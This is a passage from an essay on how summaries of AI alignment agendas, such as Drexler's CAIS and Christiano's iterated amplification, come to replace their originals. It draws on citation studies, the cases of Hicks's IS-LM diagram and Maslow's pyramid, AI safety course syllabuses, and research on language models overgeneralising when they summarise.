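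Citing the original didn't guarantee an accurate description, though. The same paper concludes that CAIS allows AIs to be superintelligent in narrow domains but not general or "truly agentic". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also describes CAIS as a collection of "powerful but narrow AIs". But Drexler expected some services to be agents, and a service with a narrow task can still know a great deal. His favourite example is a translation system that translates better because it also knows psychology, history and chemistry. Shah repeats this example and stresses that the system would need a detailed understanding of the world, so it is hard to blame him for the mistake.

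A later critique shows how difficult it can be to find the source of a misreading. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, from 2023, begins by linking to the report and to two summaries. Its writer had got the impression, "which may not have been Drexler's intention", that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. He thought that foundation models, which are trained once and then cheaply adapted to many tasks, had made this picture outdated. Suppose, he wrote, that automating each task separately costs a trillion dollars. Companies would then automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. But if a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, almost every task becomes affordable to automate soon after the first.

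Some commenters didn't think this described Drexler's view. One could not see how Drexler's writing gave that impression, and wondered whether people were confusing narrow goals with narrow knowledge. Another remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole CAIS ecosystem on one floor of DeepMind's building. But the critic was partly right. Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many services.

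### What Drexler did about the summary

Drexler responded to Shah soon after the post appeared, and they exchanged emails. With Drexler's permission, Shah published an edited selection as a comment and linked to it at the top and bottom of the post. Drexler mainly objected to Shah's opinion that one large system, trained as a whole, would eventually outperform a collection of services. He thought this was an illusion that comes from hiding the machinery inside an opaque box. He doesn't mention the definition in the published selection, perhaps because he found it acceptable or had more important things to argue about.

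Drexler also kept writing about the agenda, and in 2023 he published his own short summaries of most of the report's sections, based on ChatGPT drafts, with comments on how each section had held up. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also wrote that such agents would probably come despite the services. A newcomer who reads only Shah's post learns the agenda as it stood in January 2019. LessWrong's entry still defines services as bounded, though Drexler's summary of the section on what services are does not.

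Drexler's readers also had a choice of summaries. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) four days after Shah's post. He wrote it before reading Shah's post and revised it after Drexler commented on early drafts. Alexander and McCluskey wrote reviews the same year. LessWrong's entry recommends Shah's post, but anybody who compared two of these accounts could see which points depended on the writer.

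### What seems to make replacement likelier

These two agendas and IDA were all chosen because each had a well-known summary, so the pattern they share may not hold for other agendas.

People seem to read a summary when the original is long or difficult, but they still cite the original. Bostrom's book and Drexler's report are both far longer than any of Christiano's essays on amplification, and researchers cite both. Each is a single document with a title and a date, and Drexler's report even has a "Cite as" line on its first page. Christiano's ideas were spread over blog posts until a paper came out in October 2018, and academics then cited the paper. Researchers are therefore probably more likely to leave an original out of their references because it is scattered than because it is long.

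Summaries replaced the original's content where they had something the original lacked. Cotra had a start-to-finish example and a list of conditions, and Shah had a one-sentence definition. Drexler had used the word "service" hundreds of times without giving it one fixed meaning, so a wiki editor who needed a definition would naturally take Shah's. It is short, can stand alone and sounds like Drexler because most of the wording is his. Urban's Turry is at least as memorable, but Bostrom's readers already had examples of their own.

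A name may matter less than the IDA case suggests. Cotra's abbreviation spread although Christiano had his own name for the scheme. Drexler named CAIS himself, and Shah and the later critics all use that name. The term "mesa-optimizers" also comes from the original, the 2019 paper, and Scott Alexander and the video maker Robert Miles both used it in the titles of their popular explanations. Keeping the original's name makes the original easier to find, but it didn't stop Shah's definition of CAIS from passing as Drexler's.

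Having the original author still around didn't help much either. Christiano answered questions about Cotra's wording for years, and Drexler replied to Shah and later updated the report, but neither added a correction where newcomers encounter the wording. A summary presumably replaces the original even more easily when the author stops writing about the agenda, but none of these three cases is a clear example of that.

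## Why do summaries displace their sources?

Three alignment agendas are too few to show why some summaries displace their sources. Studies of citation in other fields have much larger samples, and the effects of two older cases, in economics and psychology, have had decades to appear.

### What happens to papers after a review covers them

McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, asked whether review articles send readers to the papers they cover or take citations away from them. They treated everything published in the 52 Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to survey their fields, as a review. Their sample contained about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. Reviews had cited roughly 509,000 of these at least once.

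Most papers lose citations as they age, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. So McMahan and McFarland predicted each paper's yearly citations from its age, length, journal and reference list. They also included how often other writers cited a paper alongside reviewed papers, as a stand-in for how likely a review was to cover it. Then they looked for a break in the pattern after a review appeared, leaving out citations from the reviews themselves.

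In the model's baseline, a paper received about 11 percent fewer citations in every year after a review first cited it, and about 30 percent fewer after a third review did. When the model accounted for the characteristics of the papers that reviews actually cited, the median loss was nearly 40 percent per review. These estimates differ so much that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The model also predicted that about 30 percent of reviewed papers would be cited at least slightly more, and that roughly an eighth of those would more than double their citations.

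Summaries probably displace their sources in reference lists because writers have limited room for references and cite one review instead of the many papers it covers. Citation counts can't show whether those writers also read the papers.

Reviews also changed which papers people cited together. McMahan and McFarland drew networks that linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Before a review, a typical research area consisted of tight clusters with few links between them. In the seven years afterwards, more of the links ran through a handful of central papers, often ones that had already connected separate clusters. Some of this would have happened anyway, so they compared about 6,500 reviews with as many similar articles that were not Annual Reviews. The difference remained but was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation or less on both of their measures.

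McMahan (2021), in *Does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations*, points out that another reviewer might have put different papers at the centre. He also finds it hard to imagine how anyone could make sense of a growing literature without reviews. Both points apply to a distiller, who must choose what to emphasise and is useful because of that choice.

### What copied misprints reveal

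Finding out whether people read what they cite is harder. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprinted references for evidence. A famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two writers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so most of the repeats must come from copying another paper's reference list.

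If T is the number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints, then T − D writers repeated somebody else's mistake. Giving the other D the benefit of the doubt, the share of writers who consulted the original is roughly

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

But some of those 45 probably copied the reference too and added a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new writer finds the paper through an existing reference list. The writer consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies the reference, and may introduce a new misprint either way. Allowing for the gradual growth in citations, they estimated R at about 0.17, which they summarised as about 20 percent of citers reading the original. In a larger study of twelve papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they concluded that writers had copied 70 to 90 percent of scientific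 citations from other reference lists.

Critics raised several objections, and Simkin and Roychowdhury tested some of them using citations of the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper. Some authors repeat their own misprints, and correcting for this raised the simple estimate from 23 to 29 percent. Some misprints are also easier to make than others. But even a slip that accounted for one in fifty misprints should have appeared only about four times among 196, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The citation database had also introduced some errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations against the citing articles, 16 were correct.

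A harder objection to answer is that someone can copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury argued that someone with the original at hand has little reason to copy its details from an unreliable list, though they admitted they couldn't rigorously prove this. The argument seems weaker for a famous paper, which a physicist might have read years earlier and no longer have on the desk. Later, in *Theory of citing* (2011), they also acknowledged that misprinted citations are not a representative sample, and that the cited paper is less likely to have been read than with citations in general. Their figure is best understood as an estimate of where writers got the reference, and only a loose estimate of how many had read the paper.

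They also describe a smaller study that gives better evidence about content. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole quoted a passage from the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and introduced three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited the Coles and also quoted the passage. Six of the seven repeated all three distortions, and the meaning of the passage changed in the process. The sample is tiny, but shared distortions in a quotation are much more direct evidence of which version the writers used than a shared page number is.

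### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single medical claim through the literature. Many papers on the muscle disease inclusion body myositis state that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that addressed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

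In "How citation distortions create unfounded authority," Steven Greenberg compared four influential papers whose data supported a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis with six whose data weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten, although nobody had refuted the critical data. The laboratory that produced all four supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones, so writers seem to have been ignoring the results rather than the researchers.

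Review articles helped spread this selection. Greenberg traced every chain of citations from one paper to the next and found that 63 percent ran through a single review that contained no new data on the claim, compared with 2 percent for a randomly chosen paper. Chains multiply quickly, since a review that cites ten papers and is cited by ten later ones creates at least a hundred, so the figure doesn't mean that 63 percent of readers relied on the review. But a mistake or omission in that review had unusually many routes into later work.

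Greenberg also found that a statement could become more certain through repetition alone. One early paper suggested that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers described this timing as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, using 37 citations as support. Nine of those citations were to papers that did not discuss the timing.

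The distortions also appeared in successful grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine that mentioned the claim, and eight of them selectively cited the supportive evidence or presented something as established when the cited work had not established it. Some used such statements to justify the proposed research.

The study doesn't show that the claim is false, and people may reasonably disagree about how to classify some of the statements. A second investigator checked the text and citations for only 17 percent of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same patterns in research on removing cancer that has spread to the lungs. The two topics aren't a random sample of medical claims, so the studies can't show how common the problem is.

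### How often a citation fails to support the claim

Baethge and Jergas (2025) come closer to a general rate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which combines 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 "quotations". A quotation here is any claim that a medical paper attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0) and about 8 percent were seriously wrong. One paper, for example, made a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a typical minor error, a paper reported 42 patients when the source had reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

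Accuracy had not improved since the first studies in the 1980s. The new figure is lower than the total error rate of 25.4 percent that the same two researchers had estimated in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), but they got 17.0 percent when they recalculated the older studies with the newer method of counting. Individual studies varied widely, and more prestigious journals were only slightly more accurate. The problem may not be limited to medicine. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2 percent of the cited articles did not support the claim at all.

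These figures are limited evidence of how often summaries replace their sources. In 2015, references that led to an intermediate source, such as a review, instead of the original accounted for less than a sixth of the problems. That category excludes writers who take a description from a review but cite the original. In those cases, checkers find nothing wrong if the review was accurate, and otherwise record an ordinary misquotation, just as they would if the writer had misread the original. So the meta-analysis can't show whether replacement in content is rare or common among the 16.9 percent.

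### How many retellings can an error survive?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a summary contains an error and writers retell it in a chain, each working from the previous version. If a share r of writers checks the original and corrects the error, it survives n retellings with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.2 and n = 5, this is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the error has about a one-in-three chance of lasting through five retellings. After ten, the chance is about 11 percent.

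The value 0.2 is close to Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate, but they estimated the chance that someone consults the original. A person can look up a paper for its page number and never notice that the usual description of it is wrong. If only half of those who consult the original notice the error, r falls to 0.1 and the error's chance of surviving five retellings rises to 59 percent.

The biggest omission in the single-chain model is that retellings branch, so the model makes errors look much easier to remove than they are. If five writers work directly from the summary, with r = 0.2, on average four of them repeat the error, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 percent. Correcting one text leaves the other four unchanged, and people may go on to read mainly one of those.

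The formula also doesn't distinguish between errors or between writers. People check a startling claim, but they may never suspect an error that makes the idea easier to follow. Some writers drop the point or add errors of their own. And the formula assumes that the original gives one clear answer, which Christiano's readers often didn't have.

### Keynes in two curves

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes tried to explain why an economy can stay stuck with high unemployment. The book is notoriously difficult and contains only one diagram. A year later the economist John Hicks published "Mr. Keynes and the 'Classics'", which reduced the core of the theory to two curves.

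The first curve, IS, shows the combinations of interest rate and national income at which saving equals investment. The second, which Hicks called LL and economists now call LM, shows the combinations at which people want to hold exactly the amount of money available. The economy is in balance where the curves cross. A student can work out the effect of more government spending by moving the IS curve to the right, which raises both income and the interest rate. Roy Harrod and James Meade presented similar accounts of Keynes at the same 1936 conference as Hicks, but generations of students learned Hicks's diagram as Keynesian economics.

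Keynes seemed content with Hicks's article. In March 1937 he wrote to Hicks that he had found it very interesting and had "next to nothing to say by way of criticism". He added some comments, including that Hicks gave too much weight to current income, when a decision to invest depends on the income people expect. That year he also published a restatement of his theory that strongly emphasized how little anyone can know about the distant future. Hicks's two curves leave out this uncertainty because drawing them requires treating expectations as fixed.

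Hicks later had doubts of his own. By the time he published "IS-LM: An Explanation" in the winter of 1980–81, the diagram had been in textbooks for decades. He still thought it useful as a "classroom gadget" but questioned how much more it could do. Drawing the curves requires assuming that expectations are settled for the period, but in Keynes's theory an important reason people hold money is that they are uncertain about what will happen.

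Economists still disagree about whether Hicks misrepresented Keynes or captured the usable part of the theory. Keynes's approving letter to Hicks doesn't settle this, since an author may approve of a summary out of politeness or because it is right about the points he cares about at the time. Whether or not Hicks's diagram was accurate, it had the advantage that a teacher could draw it on a blackboard and set an exam question on it.

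### Maslow's pyramid

In 1943 the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that human needs form a hierarchy. Physiological needs such as hunger come first, then safety, love, esteem and self-actualization, which means fulfilling one's potential. Management students know this as Maslow's pyramid. In *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019) found no pyramid in his publications or the archived papers they searched.

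Bridgman and colleagues traced how Maslow's hierarchy of needs came to be drawn as a pyramid. Douglas McGregor, a management scholar, used the hierarchy in a 1957 address at MIT. He credited Maslow and warned that his own account overgeneralised and left out important qualifications. A magazine then reprinted an article based on the address for the 30,000 members of the American Management Association, without the credit or the warning. Also in 1957, Keith Davis drew the hierarchy in a textbook as a flight of steps with a man in business clothes climbing them. The earliest pyramid that Bridgman and colleagues found is in a 1960 article by Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist, on how money motivates employees.

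McDermid didn't cite Davis, but Bridgman and colleagues infer that he drew on Davis because both called the top level "self-realization", whereas Maslow wrote "self-actualization" and McGregor "self-fulfillment". The label "social" shows that textbooks relied on intermediaries too. Several credit Maslow with a level of "social" needs, but he didn't use that term for the level in the works they cite, and it probably comes from McGregor. These labels are the same kind of clue as A[0] in the survey by Ji and colleagues.

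The simplification also changed the theory. McGregor wrote that a satisfied need no longer motivates anyone, and the pyramid's horizontal lines suggest that people finish one level before starting the next. Maslow had called this a "false impression". He thought most people are partly satisfied and partly unsatisfied in all their basic needs at once, and that several needs usually shape any one action. He also listed exceptions to the order. Textbooks now criticise Maslow for the rigidity he had rejected, much as Armstrong criticised Christiano for a scheme without corrigibility.

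Maslow did not correct the record either. He praised McGregor for doing "a very fine job" with the 1957 address, and did little about the pyramid in the ten years he lived after McDermid's article. Bridgman and colleagues think the simplified version suited him because he felt undervalued by psychologists, was worried about money, and was being paid by managers to speak and consult.

Maslow's pyramid also suited consultants, who wanted a framework they could sell, and textbook writers in the new management field of the late 1970s and early 1980s, who wanted theories that looked practical and were easy to test in an exam. Until the 1980s a ladder was a common alternative. Bridgman and colleagues consider it more faithful to Maslow, since a person on a ladder touches several rungs at once and can climb down. They attribute much of the pyramid's success to its shape, but concede this is hard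 to prove. A memorable device isn't always enough. In 1959 another writer offered managers four needs whose initials spelled "soar", and hardly anyone remembers them.

### What carries over to alignment

The loss of qualifications applies best to alignment research, because it has already happened there. Ji and colleagues turned Cotra's assumption into a fact, and LessWrong's entry on AI services turned something Drexler called typical into a definition. Greenberg's study and the reprint of McGregor's address show that the same thing happens in fields with journals, editors and referees. In each case, somebody shortened or restated a passage and removed the words that showed how far to trust it.

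Alignment writers also borrow from a summary while citing the original, as the textbook authors did with Maslow's "social" needs. They likely do so for the same reason, which is that reading the original takes time and the summary seems good enough.

A summary is probably also more likely to displace its source if its form is easy to teach. Hicks used a diagram, McDermid a pyramid and Cotra the example of a personal assistant, and each let people explain the idea without returning to the source. But all three summaries succeeded, and a fair test would compare summaries with and without such a device, including forgotten ones.

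The drop in citations that McMahan and McFarland measured is untested in alignment and may not occur there in the same way. Their data come from the Web of Science, which indexes journals and so omits the forum posts that contain much of the field's theory. Citing a review also saves a writer a lot of space because the review covers dozens of papers, whereas Cotra summarised one person's agenda, so citing her instead of Christiano saves no space.

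Misprints can't show whether a forum writer read the original either, because forum writers mostly refer to one another with hyperlinks, and a copied link looks exactly like one found by reading the original. The error rates from medicine may be too low or too high for forums. Forum posts rarely go through formal review, which could make mistakes more common. But people could also catch more of them, because the author of the original may reply in the comments and readers can often check the original with one click, though they may not do so.

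Greenberg's method would transfer most easily, because it depends on what people wrote about a single claim, not on a citation index. A researcher could take the claim that iterated amplification starts with a nearly human-level AI and collect every statement of it since March 2018 from papers, posts, comments and course materials. For each one, the researcher would record whether the writer presents the claim as an assumption or a fact, and any text cited or linked. The dataset by Kirchner and colleagues would supply many of the early texts, and public edit histories would show when a qualification disappeared. Private conversations would still be missing, and much of the copying in this field may happen in them.

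## What do courses and AI assistants give newcomers?

Course assignments are the weakest of the five signs that Cotra's post became the canonical version. Recent syllabuses mostly list it as optional or leave it out. But Christiano's own writing has been disappearing from them too, and a text that BlueDot Impact wrote for its students is taking its place.

### What the syllabuses assign

Courses usually teach iterated amplification as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. According to *What is scalable oversight?*, an answer on the question-and-answer site aisafety.info, most approaches use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems.

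*Technical AI Safety Reading List* is an early syllabus, an undated adaptation of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course run by a group in Cambridge. It required parts of Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals and Christiano's post on HCH, the imagined tree of humans consulting one another. Cotra's post and the October 2018 paper were optional. For some other agendas, the list offered only a summary. It included Shah's post on Drexler's report and his summary of Cotra's long report on AI timelines, but neither report.

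Richard Ngo soon gave the paper a bigger role. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) describes the late-2021 version, in which the core readings were the October paper and an account of factored cognition by Ought. A year later, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* still required both and listed Cotra's post under further reading, with a note recommending the post for the analogy with AlphaGo, "as Cotra discusses". Christiano had published that analogy first, but a student working from the list would naturally credit Cotra.

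BlueDot Impact, whose founders had worked on the Cambridge course, at first assigned more original sources. In 2023 its course week *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* required both the paper and OpenAI's announcement of it, and no longer included Cotra's post. A LessWrong post of the same title then summarized that week for other readers.

From 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Scalable oversight* presented the paper alongside an introduction written in-house. The fast-track course, *Using AI to align AI*, required the introduction and made the paper optional. In the current course, *Training safer models* has 25 minutes of required reading on further safety techniques, including the introduction, but no original text on iterated amplification, even among the optional readings.

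Other groups adopt BlueDot's choices in their own courses. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* explains how local groups can reuse its discussion documents and software, and TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes its syllabus as almost a copy of BlueDot's. At MIT, MAIA's *Control & Scalable Oversight* also lists the BlueDot introduction as core reading and Christiano's HCH post as recommended reading, with the October paper much further down.

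| Syllabus | Christiano's own texts | Other people's accounts | Text written for the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | HCH post required, October paper optional | Hubinger required, Cotra optional | None |
| Ngo, late 2021 | October paper required | Ought required | Short notes |
| Ngo, late 2022 | October paper required, HCH posts optional | Ought required, Cotra optional | Short notes |
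| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | October paper and announcement required, HCH posts optional | Ought optional | None listed |
| BlueDot Impact, from 2024 | October paper required | Hubinger, Ought and a video by Robert Miles optional | Required |
| BlueDot Impact, fast track | October paper optional | Ought optional | Required |
| BlueDot Impact, current | None | None | Required |
| MAIA, 2026 | HCH post and October paper optional | Miles's video optional | BlueDot's introduction required |

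This may have little to do with a preference for summaries. BlueDot's introduction reports that by early 2024 hardly any safety research was still exploring task decomposition directly, and course designers have good reason to spend less time on a method few people are working on. The original 2018 paper on debate, a rival method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, also went from required to optional reading and was then dropped. However, the current course still offers newer papers on debate as optional reading, while the introduction is its only remaining reading on iterated amplification.

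### What the newer texts teach

BlueDot Impact's introduction, *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?*, explains iterated amplification through book summaries. Checking an AI's summary of a whole book is slow, so the AI summarises each page, then each chapter from the page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries, and a person can check each stage. The example is clear and doesn't need a nearly human starting model, A[0], so BlueDot's students avoid Cotra's best-known error.

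Newcomers may pick up a different version of the scheme from BlueDot's introduction. It treats "iterated amplification" as splitting up tasks, and "iterated amplification and distillation (IDA)" as a version that adds a training step. But Christiano's October paper, which uses the shorter name, trains a model on the amplified system's answers throughout. BlueDot has split the single scheme that Christiano and Cotra describe into two. The introduction also credits the idea to OpenAI in 2018, without naming Christiano or mentioning his earlier essays. It presents the method only as a way to get better feedback, and omits the argument that each round must preserve alignment, which was Cotra's reason for explaining the scheme.

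The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, keeps that argument. Its publisher, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says in *AI Safety ATLAS* that it wants to turn scattered research into systematic knowledge and save readers hours of piecing it together. The chapter *Scalable Oversight* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) gives a much fuller account than BlueDot's.

Grey and Segerie's section on iterated amplification cites Christiano, but the first three limitations it lists are Cotra's three conditions in the same order. One is that the distilled model must behave "as the overseer would", which is nearly the wording Christiano called sloppy in 2018. Another, like Cotra's second condition, refers to "subroutines" that avoid "misaligned optimization". The match is too close to be a coincidence, though Grey and Segerie could have taken it from a text that had already copied Cotra. A later item is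 that a distilled model may lose some of the amplified system's capabilities, which fits Christiano's view better and is in tension with the first item.

The section also covers reliability amplification, which Cotra left out. If a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time, and ten of its decisions must all be right, the whole process fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

Grey and Segerie suggest having three copies of the model answer separately and taking a majority vote. If the copies' mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But copies of the same model, given the same patient's symptoms, may well make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

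Grey and Segerie explain distillation as it is used in ordinary machine learning, where a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to each possible answer. That doesn't fit Christiano's scheme very well, because a human working with a team of assistants usually produces an answer without giving a probability for every alternative. It also brings back the idea that distillation is imitation, although Grey and Segerie mention reinforcement learning as one way to train the first model.

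The answer on aisafety.info, *What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?*, makes a different error. A copy from October 2024 first describes a process that starts with weak AI systems. But a few paragraphs later, a group of human experts trains the first agent, which comes out "better than the experts that trained it". Amplification then means copying this superhuman agent to train the next one, with no human directing the copies. This makes the first agent more capable than Cotra's nearly human A[0], and it moves the gain in capability from the amplify step to the distill step. The error probably wasn't inherited, because the answer cites a talk by Christiano and the October paper, not Cotra, and neither Cotra nor the paper makes the first model superhuman.

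So dropping Cotra's post from a syllabus removed some of its errors without bringing students closer to what Christiano wrote. Each new writer made new mistakes, and in two of these three cases the reading list doesn't include the original, which students would need to catch them.

### The hours available

Teachers have a strong practical case for summaries. The Cambridge course came after a reading group on technical papers, where newcomers couldn't follow and left, while experienced members kept explaining the same basics. Ngo's 2022 curriculum allowed about two hours of preparation a week and required no background in machine learning. In several places it listed blog posts about papers and left the papers themselves to people with more training.

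Other courses have even less time. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) assigns no work outside the weekly meeting. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* asks for two to three hours of reading and writing per unit, but each unit has to cover several topics for a mix of researchers, engineers and recent graduates. Ngo estimated that the October paper takes 35 minutes to read, ten minutes more than BlueDot now allots to all the required reading in that part of its course.

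Ngo estimated that Cotra's post would take 20 minutes to read. Replacing the paper with it would have saved only 15 minutes in a week with 110 minutes of core readings. He kept the paper, perhaps because it included experiments and a more technical description.

Students can benefit from original texts without reading all of them. Ngo often assigned only part of a text, such as the first three sections of the debate paper. In another week, he asked students to read four blog posts, then the full paper behind whichever interested them most. This adds little reading and lets students see at least once how a summary differs from its source. For iterated amplification, a teacher could assign the passage in the October paper that lists its simplifications, or the short exchange in which Christiano told Slepnev what the first stage doesn't need.

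In a comment on Ngo's 2021 announcement, a participant in the first round of the Cambridge course wrote that they had never considered that an AGI might not pursue goals, because popular introductions, including Urban's, seemed to assume it would. Ngo's essay on goals and agency changed their mind. They had noticed that the revised syllabus made a reading on this question optional, so every required text for that week assumed goal-directed AI. Ngo agreed and looked for a replacement. This is one person's recollection, and Ngo's essay is itself partly an introduction. Still, a student who had read only the usual summaries would not have known that this assumption was open to question.

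How much this matters also depends on who the students are. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, and it recruits people who want to work in AI safety. Many of them won't have read the introduction to scalable oversight. Those who read it but now work on something else probably won't have another occasion to learn that iterated amplification and IDA are the same thing.

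### AI assistants as distillers

A newcomer can now ask an AI assistant for a summary instead of following a syllabus. The best measurements of what such summaries lose come from medicine and general science. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full articles they summarized, all from leading journals.

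Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the quantity and described a whole category (as in "parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They compared each summary with the original text to see whether it went beyond what the researchers wrote. They didn't assess whether the broader claim was true.

For all models together, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in their summaries as in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, not percentages. If half of the experts' summaries had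 contained a generalised conclusion, about 83 percent of the models' summaries would have. The experts' summaries did not differ detectably from the articles in this respect.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarise the abstracts, the number of summaries containing one was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. The Claude models' results did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

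Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies often made matters worse. With that instruction, ChatGPT-4o went from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their wording is, to zero reduced the odds by 76 percent compared with 0.7. But people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change the temperature.

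These numbers partly reflect a strict definition. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts the same as turning a finding into medical advice, though few readers would consider the two equally serious. Scientists also write this way, and 108 of the 200 original abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (*Generics in science communication*, 2025) note that language models often adopt scientists' habit of making unquantified statements about whole categories. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the earlier ChatGPT-4o. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so today's assistants may be much better or worse.

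A research agenda has few patients or past-tense results to generalise from. Its qualifications are phrases such as "we assume" and "we can hope", and this experiment didn't test whether models drop them. It would be surprising if models that drop "in this sample" reliably kept "we assume", particularly as the *AI Alignment* survey, which was written by people, omits exactly those words. This is an inference, but somebody could easily test it by having several models summarise Cotra's post and checking what happens to A[0].

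One small example from alignment is the AI-generated audio version of the Atlas chapter, for which Grey and Segerie publish a list of known errors. According to one entry, the audio presents amplification as a team of AIs working together, when that is "just an example". The written chapter gives several ways to amplify an overseer, including asking more human experts. Shah's definition of a service narrowed Drexler's idea in a similar way.

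### Could summaries and assistants reinforce each other?

An AI assistant that answers without looking up sources depends on its training data, which for iterated amplification probably includes more retellings than originals. If the assistant repeats the most common retelling, and people use its answers in new posts and course notes, those texts can end up in the training data of later models. That retelling would then become even more common without anyone choosing it.

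How bad this gets depends on how the assistant chooses among conflicting accounts. Suppose 60 percent of the texts on a topic contain an error, and people relying on an assistant then write as many new texts as already exist. If the assistant repeats each account in proportion to how common it is, the share with the error stays at about 60 percent. If it always gives the majority account, the share rises to 80 percent. But if only 40 percent of the original texts had contained the error, always giving the majority account would have reduced the share to 20 percent. An assistant that does this reinforces whatever most texts already claim, whether or not it is correct.

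Nobody appears to have done the count that would show which side of that line the nearly human A[0] is on. BlueDot and the Atlas both avoid that version, so an assistant might well get A[0] right. The split between iterated amplification and IDA could spread more easily in such a loop, because BlueDot and the Atlas both teach a version of it and local groups copy BlueDot's materials. The loop could affect references too. If assistants favour already heavily cited works, they will probably send a student to the October paper, which credits the right person but has little on safety.

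Some parts of this loop are better supported than others. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how models broaden the claims in a text they are given, and the reading lists show that courses reuse one another's summaries. The chatbot Sparrow has drawn on LessWrong's reference entry, a secondary account of this agenda. The remaining steps, in which the assistant's answers make their way into new texts and then into the next model, are conjecture in this case.

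Assistants could just as well make newcomers less reliant on summaries. An assistant can read all of Christiano's scattered essays and comments at once. A student could give it the forum series, Zhu's FAQ and the comments, then ask how capable the first model has to be. The assistant could find Christiano's reply to Slepnev, which readers in 2018 would have found only by scrolling through a long discussion. It could also point out where two of the originals disagree, which a short summary usually obscures.

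Having the original text doesn't guarantee a faithful summary, however. When Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were still about 24 times as high in ChatGPT-4o's summaries as in the articles. A student can instead ask for the exact passage and a link to it, then check the answer by reading a few sentences of Christiano.

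## Does review by the original author prevent errors?

Even someone who checks a summary against everything Christiano wrote can get his views wrong, because he may have changed his mind since. An obvious safeguard is to have him read the summary before it comes out. He did this for at least two summaries of iterated amplification, and he published a third on his own blog. His review removed many false statements, including one that nobody else could have caught, but it did much less to fix omissions.

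### From hosting a post to commenting line by line

Cotra's post appeared on Christiano's blog in March 2018. He presumably read it first, but readers could infer this only from where it was published. When Slepnev later quoted one of the post's conditions to him, Christiano called the wording sloppy and said he would probably correct it, but he didn't.

Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* came out that summer after much closer review. Zhu, who had been very confused about the agenda, compared notes with other confused people and went back to Christiano many times. Earlier drafts contained "serious errors", which Christiano asked him to correct. According to a note near the top of the published version, Christiano has no major disagreements with it and considers it a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have expressed many small points differently. Zhu doesn't list the serious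 errors, so readers can't tell what they were.

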